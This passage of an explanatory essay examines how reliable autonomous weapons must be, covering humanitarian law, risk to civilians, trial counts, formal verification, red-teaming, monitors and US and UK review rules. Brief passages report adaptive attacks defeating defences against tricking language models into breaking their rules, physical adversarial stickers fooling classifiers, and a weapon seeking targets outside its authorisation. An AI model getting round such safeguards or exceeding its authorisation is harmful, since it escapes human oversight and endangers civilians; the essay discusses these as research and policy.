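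Lewis says the changes moved important decisions to a calmer time, before anyone had to shoot. His report gives no figures for the fall, and a comparison of before and after can't exclude other causes. But if he is roughly right, a weapon that outperformed troops in 2008 might have done worse than the same troops two years later. The weapon's users could adopt the better planning too, so a fair comparison would give the weapon and the troops the same preparation.

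But armed forces don't always follow their own best practice. In August 2021, long after these reforms, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) calls the causes "all too familiar". The military mistook an aid worker for an Islamic State fighter and did not see children outside the frame of the drone's video. Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, notes an official finding that a lack of high-resolution video contributed. Software better at recognising fighters might have spared the aid worker if he had been alone, but it could not have detected children outside the camera's view.

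Whether an autonomous weapon should be held to best human practice depends on what alternatives the commander actually has. If a patient, well-informed team is available, sending a machine that does worse exposes civilians to needless danger. If the only alternative is a tired unit with poor information, insisting on best practice could mean rejecting a weapon that would have saved lives.

### What a reasonable commander would do

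Humanitarian law takes roughly this approach, because it requires only feasible precautions. *Amended Protocol II*, the 1996 agreement on mines and booby-traps, defines these as precautions that are practicable in the circumstances at the time, given both humanitarian and military considerations. The main test is what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available.

The law sets no maximum error rate for choosing targets, and it doesn't define how many civilian deaths are "excessive" in relation to a given military advantage. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but doesn't specify how much doubt is enough. Striking the wrong target 5 per cent of the time therefore doesn't by itself make a weapon lawful or unlawful.

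The commander at the river may have a team with anti-tank missiles who would strike the wrong vehicle 2 per cent of the time. If she can reasonably accept the risk to the team, she should send them instead of an autonomous weapon that would strike the wrong vehicle 5 per cent of the time. If her only alternative is to shell the road, the same autonomous weapon may be the more careful choice. She may also have to wait, or do nothing. Worse alternatives could never justify a weapon that she can't direct at a military objective, because the law forbids indiscriminate attacks whatever else is available.

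The comparison can also favour machines. Lewis proposes that states measure how often autonomous and other weapons strike people or things by mistake. He argues that if autonomous weapons do so less often, using them might count as a feasible precaution, which the law could then require. Marguiles cites scholars who think the duty of constant care already includes efforts to use technology such as AI to give planners better information. This claim is more modest because software can inform a planner without choosing targets.

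Different errors can fall under different rules, though. *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL* distinguishes civilian deaths that a commander expected and judged proportionate from deaths caused by misidentification or by civilians nobody knew were there. A single figure for "civilian casualties" combines all of these. A weapon that makes few selection errors but has a large warhead could kill more civilians than one that selects targets badly but has a small warhead. Only the selection errors are evidence about how well a weapon recognises targets.

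The reasonable-commander standard is weak because armed forces largely apply it to themselves, often after people have died. Drake's *Evaluating Autonomous Weapons Systems* describes the American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015. A gunship took off without its list of protected buildings, its video link failed, and the coordinates it had received led to an empty field. The crew picked out a building that looked similar. Their superiors confirmed the choice without checking their own copy of the list, although the procedure required them to. The attack killed 42 people. The military found a chain of human, technical and procedural errors, gave 16 people administrative punishments and concluded that no war crime had occurred.

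A reasonable commander would have checked the list, so the Kunduz strike fell well below the standard even though nobody faced a criminal trial. If errors like this count towards soldiers' average error rate, a machine can beat that average and still fall short of the care the law expects of people.

Following the rules doesn't guarantee the least harm either. Lewis cites a 2015 study in which self-driving cars were five times as likely as ordinary cars to be in a crash, yet were never at fault. They obeyed the traffic laws but didn't anticipate other people's bad driving. The study covers an early period, when the cars had driven little, so it doesn't show how safe they are now. Lewis argues that a weapon can follow every rule its designers gave it and still kill people whom a more cautious design would have spared.

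### The numbers that weapons law does contain

Treaty law sets numerical reliability standards for some weapons. Under the technical annex to Amended Protocol II, no more than 10 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If 10 per cent of the mines fail to self-destruct, the back-up may fail in no more than about one in 100 of those.

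The United States adopted a similar rule for cluster munitions, which release many small bomblets over an area. A 2008 Pentagon policy said that after 2018 American forces would use only types that left no more than 1 per cent of their bomblets unexploded. In 2017, the Pentagon dropped the deadline when it still didn't have enough replacements ready. The rule was precise enough for outsiders to see that the military wasn't meeting it, but the Pentagon could change it because it was only a policy.

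These standards limit the live explosives a weapon leaves behind. This gives important protection to people who return to their fields after the fighting, but the standards do not measure whether the weapon hit the right person. A scattered mine that explodes under a child on the second day does not break the 30-day limit, and it leaves one fewer live mine to count toward the 120-day limit. A bomblet that lands on a school and explodes as designed does not breach the standards either.

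Leftover munitions are also much easier to count than selection errors. Engineers can scatter mines on a test range, wait 30 days and count those still live. The result may vary with the soil and the weather, but a live mine is a failure whoever is nearby. The share of attacks that are selection errors depends on where the weapon is used. With the same software, a third of attacks were wrong on the busy road and one in 200 on the empty one. A treaty could set a maximum false-alarm rate, but it would also have to specify the vehicles, weather and enemy tricks for which the limit applies, or restrict use to places where that rate would do little harm.

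The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions comes closest to regulating a weapon's choice of target. It exempts weapons that release fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition can detect and engage a single target object. But it doesn't say how often the submunition must find the right object. States could apply the existing kind of limit to the loitering weapon, for instance by requiring that no more than one in 1,000 fail to disarm when the hour ends. That limit wouldn't cover what the weapon attacks during the hour, which could include ambulances.

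### A risk that nobody agreed to

Simpson and Müller set two conditions for an acceptable error rate. Non-combatants must face a lower risk of unjust death from a force that includes the autonomous weapon than from an all-human force, and that risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. A weapon that puts non-combatants at less risk than human soldiers do would still fail the second condition if an available improvement could reduce the risk further.

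They then consider an objection about consent. The civilians in the country under attack never agreed to the new risk. The army that sends the machines keeps its own soldiers out of danger, and appears to do so by shifting the danger onto other people's civilians. To show why the total number of deaths doesn't settle the matter, Simpson and Müller borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, and add a case of their own, the last in this table:

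| Policy | Resulting risks | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Sacrifice a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, but 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| Protect half completely | None for 10 million people, and 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Sacrificing a minority causes fewer deaths than halving everyone's risk, but it leaves a million people five times worse off than before for the benefit of others, and they could reasonably object. Nobody could object in the same way to protecting half the population completely, because everyone's risk falls, although some people gain more than others.

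Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons can resemble this last policy, because they can remove all risk to the attacking country's soldiers and also lower the risk to civilians. They compare the weapon to a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam could collapse, which is a new danger, but the villagers still gain if they are less likely to drown than before. Civilians didn't consent to the risk from human soldiers either, so they could reasonably prefer the machines if they are safer.

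This is a good reply as long as the risk falls for every group of civilians. But machine errors tend to concentrate on whatever resembles the target, so the risk may not fall for some groups. Suppose human soldiers would kill 20 of a district's 10,000 civilians, with everyone at equal risk, while autonomous weapons would kill ten. If eight of those ten are among the 200 people who work in armoured ambulances, the crews' risk rises from 0.2 to 4 per cent, while almost everyone else's falls by nine-tenths. Total deaths halve, but the result looks like the policy that sacrifices a minority.

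Defense One's article raises a similar problem with cars. Suppose self-driving cars prevented 90 per cent of road deaths, an enormous benefit, but a human driver could easily have prevented each of the deaths that remained. Brookings' *Understanding the Errors Introduced by Military AI Applications* likewise predicts that machines will reduce some human mistakes and introduce new kinds. Simpson and Müller's test would be fairer to those who bear the new risk if it required an army to show that no identifiable group was in greater danger than before, or to keep the weapon away from any group that was.

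They also assume in their comparison that the war will happen either way, though they acknowledge that a weapon that keeps soldiers safe may make governments more willing to fight. If such a weapon doubled the chance of a war, civilians would be better off only if it also cut the risk they face during that war by more than half.

A community could decide how much risk it is willing to accept instead of starting from the record of human soldiers. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues adapt a method from climate science to assess the hazard, the people and things exposed to it, their vulnerability, and the measures that would reduce the harm. At the river, the hazard includes the warhead and the software's errors. The farmers are exposed, and those who can't leave are especially vulnerable. The one-hour timer and the boundary of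 the marked area reduce the danger.

The regulator would then combine the likelihood and severity of harm and compare the result with the community's "risk appetite", or how much risk it will take to achieve its aims. Based on that comparison, the regulator could ban a weapon, allow it under conditions or accept it broadly. This approach has the advantage of considering error and setting together. A highly unpredictable weapon could be acceptable under certain conditions if its actual effects were negligible, whereas a rule based only on predictability would forbid it.

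It is hard to decide whose tolerance for risk should count. A town can debate whether to live below a dam, but the farmers at the river may be citizens of the enemy state, with no say in the decision to use the weapon. The army that launches it gains most from a high limit on acceptable error. Blanchard and colleagues want a legitimate forum with many kinds of participants to set the limits, but admit that a global community is difficult to define for this purpose. The Geneva talks at least include both states that build these weapons and states whose civilians might face them. But the UN expert group could not keep the word "reliability" in its final text, so the talks are unlikely to produce an agreed number soon.

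## What testing and verification can prove before use

If the maker of the loitering weapon tests it on 299 protected vehicles and it attacks none, the maker can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the weapon would attack fewer than one such vehicle in 100. To claim fewer than one in 1,000, the maker would need 2,995 trials without a wrong attack, and for one in 10,000, 29,956.

These numbers follow from a calculation. If the weapon has a probability p of failing in each independent trial, its chance of passing all n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants this chance to be no more than 5 per cent, so that a weapon with that failure rate would very probably have failed at least once. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), where ln is the natural logarithm. For small failure rates, n is close to 3/p. If the weapon fails once, the maker can still support the claim, but needs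 over 50 per cent more trials in total.

| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure | Time for the trials with no failure, at 20 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 15 days |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 | 5 months |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 | About 47,400 | 4 years |

A weapon that fails 1 per cent of the time still has a one in 20 chance of passing the 299-trial test. If its developer responds to each failure by making a change that doesn't help and restarting the test, the weapon has a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Anyone who reads the result therefore needs to know about the abandoned attempts too.

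The formula shows how much evidence is needed to support a given failure rate, but not how low that rate should be. A commander who wanted evidence that a weapon would strike a protected vehicle in fewer than one launch in 100,000 would need about 300,000 trial launches with no such strike.

### When the trials don't resemble the war

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and representative of the conditions of use. Repeated passes over the same ambulance are not independent. If the software's errors depend mainly on the model of vehicle, 3,000 passes over 30 models are closer to 30 independent trials, and 30 trials without a failure support only a claim that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent.

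The mix of vehicles in the trials matters as well. Suppose 30 of the 2,995 protected vehicles in the maker's trials were ambulances, and the rest were lorries, cars and tractors. The weapon spared them all, so the maker claims a failure rate below 0.1 per cent. But with only 30 ambulances, the trials can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 10 per cent for them. If one protected vehicle in five near the front is an ambulance, the weapon could be attacking almost 2 per cent of the protected vehicles there, about 20 times the claimed rate. This kind of difference between trials and use is called distribution shift, and it can raise the failure rate even when the weapon hasn't changed.

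In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) contrast AI systems with mechanical ones, which typically fail in predictable and repeatable ways. The developers of a target-recognition program may not know when it will stop working reliably. Browne works for the US Air Force and Bailey for the National Intelligence University, and both want the armed forces to use AI.

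Deception is harder to allow for in testing than fog. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes how engineers from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent several days training a detection system on Marines who walked around it. The engineers then challenged eight Marines to approach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. This is an anecdote about one early system, but any enemy with time to experiment could do the same.

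A failure rate measured in testing is an average over the situations the testers sampled, but an enemy can deliberately create the situations that cause failure. If one paint scheme in 10,000 fools the software, random trials will seldom include it, but an enemy who discovers it can use it on every vehicle. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons listed spoofing, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes of failure, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

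Software updates also break the assumption. Strictly, 2,995 successful trials are evidence only about the version tested. At 20 live trials a day, they take five months, so a developer who retrains the software every week to keep up with the enemy's tactics would never finish testing one version before replacing it. Repeating the old trials is useful for checking that the new version still handles the old cases, but it doesn't show whether that version handles the new cases that prompted the update.

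Simulation makes it practical to run large numbers of trials. Browne and Bailey expect that an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases, which is consistent with the formula's result for a failure rate of about one in 1,000. But a simulator contains only the mud, smoke and tricks that its builders put in. Developers can check it by running a few hundred of the same cases in the field. If the simulator predicts which live trials fail, they have good reason to trust it for similar cases, though not for a new kind of decoy.

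### Butler and Finelli on very rare failures

Aviation engineers knew the limits of estimating reliability by counting failures in tests long before weapons used neural networks. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA (1993), explains those limits. The target for the most critical aircraft systems was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system met this target would require three times as long without a failure. Even with 1,000 copies running at once, the test would take more than 340 years.

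Butler and Finelli also examined whether having separate teams write several versions of a program, and letting the versions vote, could reduce the testing needed. If two recognition programs each mistake one ambulance in 1,000 for a troop carrier, and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about only one ambulance in a million. But mud on the red cross may fool both, in which case the pair is hardly better than either program alone. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. To show that a pair of programs achieves one error in a million, a tester would need about three million trials, so adding the second program doesn't reduce the testing.

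Few people think a loitering weapon must be as reliable as an airliner. Testing for a failure rate of one in 1,000 takes an affordable number of trials, but it is hard to make those trials resemble the war in which the weapon will be used. Butler and Finelli's argument applies more strongly to the possibility that a thousand weapons with a shared flaw will all fail on the same day. That might happen only once in decades, so an affordable set of trials is unlikely to include it.

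### Proofs about neural networks

Formal verification uses mathematical proof instead of trials. An engineer holds the neural network's internal numbers constant, describes a set of possible inputs, and states a condition the output must meet for all of them. A program called a solver proves that the condition holds, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time. A proof covers every input in the set, including billions that nobody could have tried.

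The method works best if the inputs are a few measurements with a plain meaning. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues applied it to 45 small networks from a prototype system for preventing collisions between drones and other aircraft. The inputs included the other aircraft's distance, speed and direction, so the engineers could write requirements about real situations. For example, if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the network should not advise a sharp turn. The solver proved some requirements and found counterexamples to others.

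A camera image gives a network hundreds of thousands of inputs, and nobody can write a formula for "every picture of an ambulance". Engineers therefore take one picture of an ambulance and try to prove that no small change in the brightness of its pixels would alter the label. Even this is difficult for large networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen et al., 2019) reports a statistical guarantee for 49 per cent of test pictures in a standard set with 1,000 categories. The guarantee covered changes no larger in total than altering one colour value in one pixel by half its range. Verification tools have improved a great deal since then, and researchers compare them in a yearly competition, held for the sixth time in 2025. But most proofs for image networks still concern small changes around particular pictures, and putting netting over a vehicle or viewing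 it from behind changes the image far more than that.

A proof that a neural network is safe may also fail to hold when the network runs on a real computer. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard (2021) found inputs that broke the guarantee for networks that had passed verification, because the verification software did not account for tiny rounding errors in computer arithmetic.

Better solvers can reduce these problems, but a proof about a weapon would still cover only what the engineers wrote down. Suppose the enemy's armoured ambulance shares a hull with its troop carrier, and the developers labelled pictures of that hull "troop carrier". A verifier might prove that no small change to the picture will change the label. The proof would be correct, and it would guarantee that the weapon keeps mislabelling the ambulance. A verifier could likewise have certified the Patriot software that classed a British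 Tornado as a missile, because the aircraft met the criteria in the specification. Recognising that the criteria were wrong would have taken somebody who knew which missiles Iraq had and how a landing aircraft flies.

### Looking for failures on purpose

In adversarial testing, a group often called a red team plays the enemy and searches for inputs that make the system fail, instead of drawing test cases at random. Against an autonomous weapon, the team might try paint, netting, heated decoys and false radio signals.

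Such attacks work outside the laboratory. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Kevin Eykholt, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. The network they tested classified it as a different sign in 84.8 per cent of the video frames. They designed the stickers with full knowledge of the network. An enemy may lack that knowledge at first but might gain it from the wreckage of a crashed drone, and attacks designed against one network often work on another trained for the same task.

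When testers attack a system successfully, they prove that it has a fault, which the developers can usually fix. Failing to find a fault proves much less, because the next attacker may be cleverer or more patient. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences meant to stop people from tricking language models into breaking their rules. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks got through, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

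The 90 per cent figure doesn't transfer to a tank recogniser, because language models accept any text and so give an attacker more freedom. But the original tests were misleading because the testers used attacks that weren't designed for the defence being tested, and tests of weapons can make the same mistake. A red team's report is therefore more useful if it states how long the team had, what it knew about the system, and whether it could keep trying after each fix.

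### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Developers can't foresee every disguise, but they might be able to equip a weapon to detect unfamiliar objects. A detector compares each camera image with the training images, or measures how strongly the network favours one label over the others. If the detector flags an image as too unfamiliar, the weapon holds fire or refers the decision to an operator.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs would be a good answer to distribution shift if it worked reliably. But developers test a detector on unfamiliar images they have collected, so the result depends on how well those images represent inputs nobody has encountered yet. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that under some realistic conditions, no method can learn to detect every kind of new input dependably. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong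 Questions* (2025), Yucen Li, Daohan Lu and colleagues criticise many popular methods for measuring whether the network is uncertain or whether its internal features look unusual. A network can be certain about an object unlike anything in its training and uncertain about an ordinary one in poor light.

The commander at the river most needs the detector to catch unfamiliar vehicles that look like targets, but these are the ones it is most likely to miss. A tractor with an odd trailer may look strange enough to make the weapon hold fire, but an armoured ambulance looks much like hundreds of troop carriers in the training set. If the detector catches 90 per cent of unfamiliar vehicles, the 10 per cent it misses will tend to be those that most resemble targets, so wrong strikes would probably fall by less than 90 per cent.

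### A simple monitor over a complex program

Engineers can also leave the complex program unproven and put a simple one in charge of it. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) describes this design. A complex controller runs the machine in normal conditions. A much simpler monitor checks for signs that the machine is about to leave a safe range and, if it detects any, switches control to an equally simple backup. Engineers then need to prove only the monitor, the backup and the switch from the controller to the backup.

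The American system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground works in much this way, and the US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. The method suits this problem because the danger can be measured from the aircraft's height, speed and direction and a map of the terrain. There is also a safe response, which is to roll upright and climb, and usually just enough time to carry it out.

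A loitering weapon also has a safe response, since it can break off its dive and disarm, at least until the last moments. A monitor could reliably stop it from attacking after its hour or diving at a point on a list of protected buildings. But no sensor measures whether a vehicle is a lawful target. The monitor would need its own recognition program to determine that, which would make it about as hard to verify as the program it supervises. A second sensor of a different type could help. For instance, a receiver that blocks the attack when it detects a medical vehicle's identification signal would protect any ambulance with a working transmitter.

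Arkin's ethical governor is an ambitious monitor of this sort. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) proposes comparable software for AI agents in general, including autonomous weapons. The software would check each act against a machine-readable legal instrument that names a responsible person and allows the agent's authority to be withdrawn. This could stop an agent that exceeded its permission and show afterwards who authorised what, but it would not help a weapon identify what its sensors detect.

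### Limits on place and time

A time limit is about the easiest requirement to prove. The timer is a few lines of ordinary software, and its result doesn't depend on what the camera sees, so testers can run it thousands of times. Engineers also know how to stop other parts of the system from interfering with such code. In a DARPA programme that ended in 2017, they rebuilt an unmanned helicopter's software around a small operating system with a mathematically proven core. They then gave a red team control of a less important part of the helicopter's computer, and the team could not reach the flight controls from there.

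A weapon can obey an area limit only if it can locate itself. Satellite navigation is usually accurate to within a few metres, but the enemy may jam the signal, and the weapon then has to estimate its position from its own movements. Suppose the error in that estimate grows by 10 metres a minute. After 20 minutes without a signal, the weapon may be 200 metres from its calculated position, so it should keep that position at least 200 metres inside the boundary. In a square area with two-kilometre sides, that leaves 64 per cent of the area usable. After 40 minutes, 36 per cent is left. Engineers can prove that the software shrinks the usable area correctly and disarms the weapon when too little is left.

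False navigation signals are more dangerous than jamming. If an enemy's signal makes the weapon calculate that it is over the river when it is over the next town, the software will work as designed but enforce the boundary around the wrong place. Comparing the signal with the weapon's own estimate of its movements will reveal a sudden jump in position, but a slow drift is harder to detect.

A proven limit of this kind also helps the commander judge how much harm the weapon could do. If she knows that only six protected vehicles are in the area, she knows that at most six are at risk, even if the recognition software fails completely. But this depends on her knowing what is in the area, which she cannot learn from any test of the weapon.

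### Putting the evidence into one argument

Trials, proofs and monitors each support part of the claim that a weapon is safe to use. An assurance case is a written argument that combines this evidence. It starts with a claim, such as "in open country, this weapon attacks fewer than one protected vehicle in 1,000", and breaks it into smaller claims about the sensor, the software, the timer and the training of operators. The developer lists the evidence and assumptions under each smaller claim. A reviewer can then see, for example, that the main claim depends on the assumption that no ambulance has been built on a troop carrier's hull.

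A safety case produces no evidence of its own, and it can make weak evidence look official. In September 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Its safety case had been finished the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review in 2009, found that the case had missed the dangers that caused the fire. The work had generally rested on the assumption that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. About 40 per cent of the hazards were left open and another 30 per cent unclassified. Developers of a new weapon won't have a long service record to make them complacent, but they will be under pressure to finish the safety case on time.

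Browne and Bailey propose a checklist for the same purpose. The Pentagon rates new technology on nine readiness levels, from basic principles to a system proven in operation. Browne and Bailey point out that an AI model could reach level seven, a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They would add five gates, each with a minimum standard the system must meet: alignment, justified confidence, governance, data quality, and the readiness of its users.

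Their alignment gate comes closest to a test of human intent. It covers the goals, ethical constraints and rules of engagement that commanders set. In their example, a loitering munition must respect no-strike zones and ceasefires and must not look "creatively" for targets outside its authorisation. They admit that "complete assurance of alignment is arguably impossible", especially in an open-ended environment, so they suggest thresholds. A system might pass, for example, if extensive testing showed no violation of certain constraints.

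Showing that a weapon meets a threshold of this kind again depends on the number of trials. If the weapon never strikes inside a no-strike zone in 2,995 independent and realistic tests, the developer can claim that it would do so less than once in 1,000 times. That claim doesn't cover a bridge the commander wanted left standing but never mentioned. The threshold is still useful because many failures would violate a constraint that somebody did write down. Separate thresholds also stop a developer from offsetting a poor alignment result with a good result elsewhere, which a single total score would allow.

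### What the Pentagon requires

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive requires rigorous verification and validation, and realistic tests, until there is "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will function as anticipated against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. The weapon must also finish its engagements within the area and other limits its commanders intended. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the armed forces receive them.

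The directive addresses distribution shift by requiring a new senior review of a modified weapon if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. The armed forces must also watch for changes in the design or the environment that call for more testing. The directive doesn't quantify "sufficient confidence". It requires the Pentagon's research chief to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. This would allow different thresholds for different weapons, but outsiders can't check them.

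Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming objects in sudden or massed attacks. The Phalanx gun fits that description. The directive doesn't cover mines. Exempt weapons still go through ordinary testing. The exemption makes sense for a gun with a long record over open sea, but the American systems that shot down a civilian airliner in 1988 and friendly aircraft in 2003 were also supervised air defences.

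In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). By the end of September, after the deadline had passed, no new version had appeared, according to the Russian outlet RTVI's summary of a Washington Post report (*«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*). Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a quick rewrite shortened testing and verification.

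The memorandum distinguishes reliability from robustness, which it defines as a system's ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside its intended operating conditions. Trials can establish reliability quite well but are poor at establishing robustness, because a tester has to choose the conditions. The memorandum also gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI for national security, and called for plans for an AI test range. If those methods specify how many trials to run and who may choose the trials, they could matter more than the wording of the new directive.

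*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, argues that the rewrite should also cover the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets before any drone takes off, and treat it as a weapon system in its own right. This seems right for testing, because if a server chooses the target and the drone only flies there, a perfect test record for the drone is little evidence of whether the targets are lawful.

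The rules also depend on people with time to apply them. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on four projects said their requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three officials didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that teaches these principles had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. But without monitoring, nobody would learn that the conditions of use had changed from those in the tests.

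Outsiders can see little of how the senior review works. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through it. The Pentagon has good reasons to hide a weapon's weaknesses from enemies, but it could still publish how many weapons it has reviewed and how many it has sent back. Until it does, the public can't tell whether the review is strict or a formality. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, note that the June memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than with external regulators.

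The need for such reviews may grow. The speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to American targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 and quoted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told reporters that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously today.

### British rules and the legal review of weapons that learn

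Britain's Ministry of Defence set out its approach in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), a directive known as JSP 936. It applies to all military AI, from office software to weapons, and covers each system from planning to disposal. Each major part of the ministry must name a senior officer responsible for its use of AI, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. The directive implements five principles the ministry adopted in 2022, one of which requires AI systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. Like the American directive, it sets no general limit on error rates. Britain also says that it does not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons and that people must be involved in a way that suits the context. If a loitering weapon is confined to a marked area for an hour, how much its developer would have to prove therefore depends partly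 on how much human involvement the ministry thinks those limits provide.

Britain has a further duty under Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This review covers the weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. States carry out their own reviews and needn't publish them. Only a minority are known to have a regular procedure. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but reviews new weapons under its own policy.

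Lawyers can do a rifle's legal review mostly from a description, but for an autonomous weapon they need to know how often and where it picks the wrong target. Their review can therefore be no more reliable than the test results. Sensible reviewers would approve a loitering weapon only for stated conditions, such as open country with little traffic, and tell commanders what those conditions are.

Time also limits testing and review. In September 2026, Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of weapons against drones, though many of these weapons have little to do with autonomy. The memo called for legal reviews within 10 days of the lawyers receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. He also told officials to reuse test results from other services and to grant interim approvals if testing pointed to a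 low or manageable risk. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*), so these details may have changed. The memo's reasoning is fair, because delay can also kill soldiers who have no defence against drones. Ten days may be enough for lawyers who have good evidence, but a test result from a desert base is weak evidence of how the same system will perform beside a busy airport.

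Software that keeps learning is the hardest case for any of these procedures, because soldiers may use a different version from the one the lawyers reviewed. An army can meet the ICRC's objection to weapons that change during an attack by freezing the software before launch and retraining it only between missions, but it then has to decide which changes need a new review. Counting altered lines of code won't help, since retraining can change every number inside a network and barely affect its behaviour, or fix a problem with decoys while creating an unnoticed one with ambulances.

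The lawyers could instead approve a rule for updates. A retrained version might enter service without a full review if it passed a fixed number of trials with no more wrong attacks than its predecessor. The testers would have to keep the test cases secret and replace them regularly, or the developers would eventually train the software to pass those particular cases. If the limit is one wrong attack in 1,000, each update would need about 3,000 new, realistic trials, and armies at war may want updates every few weeks.
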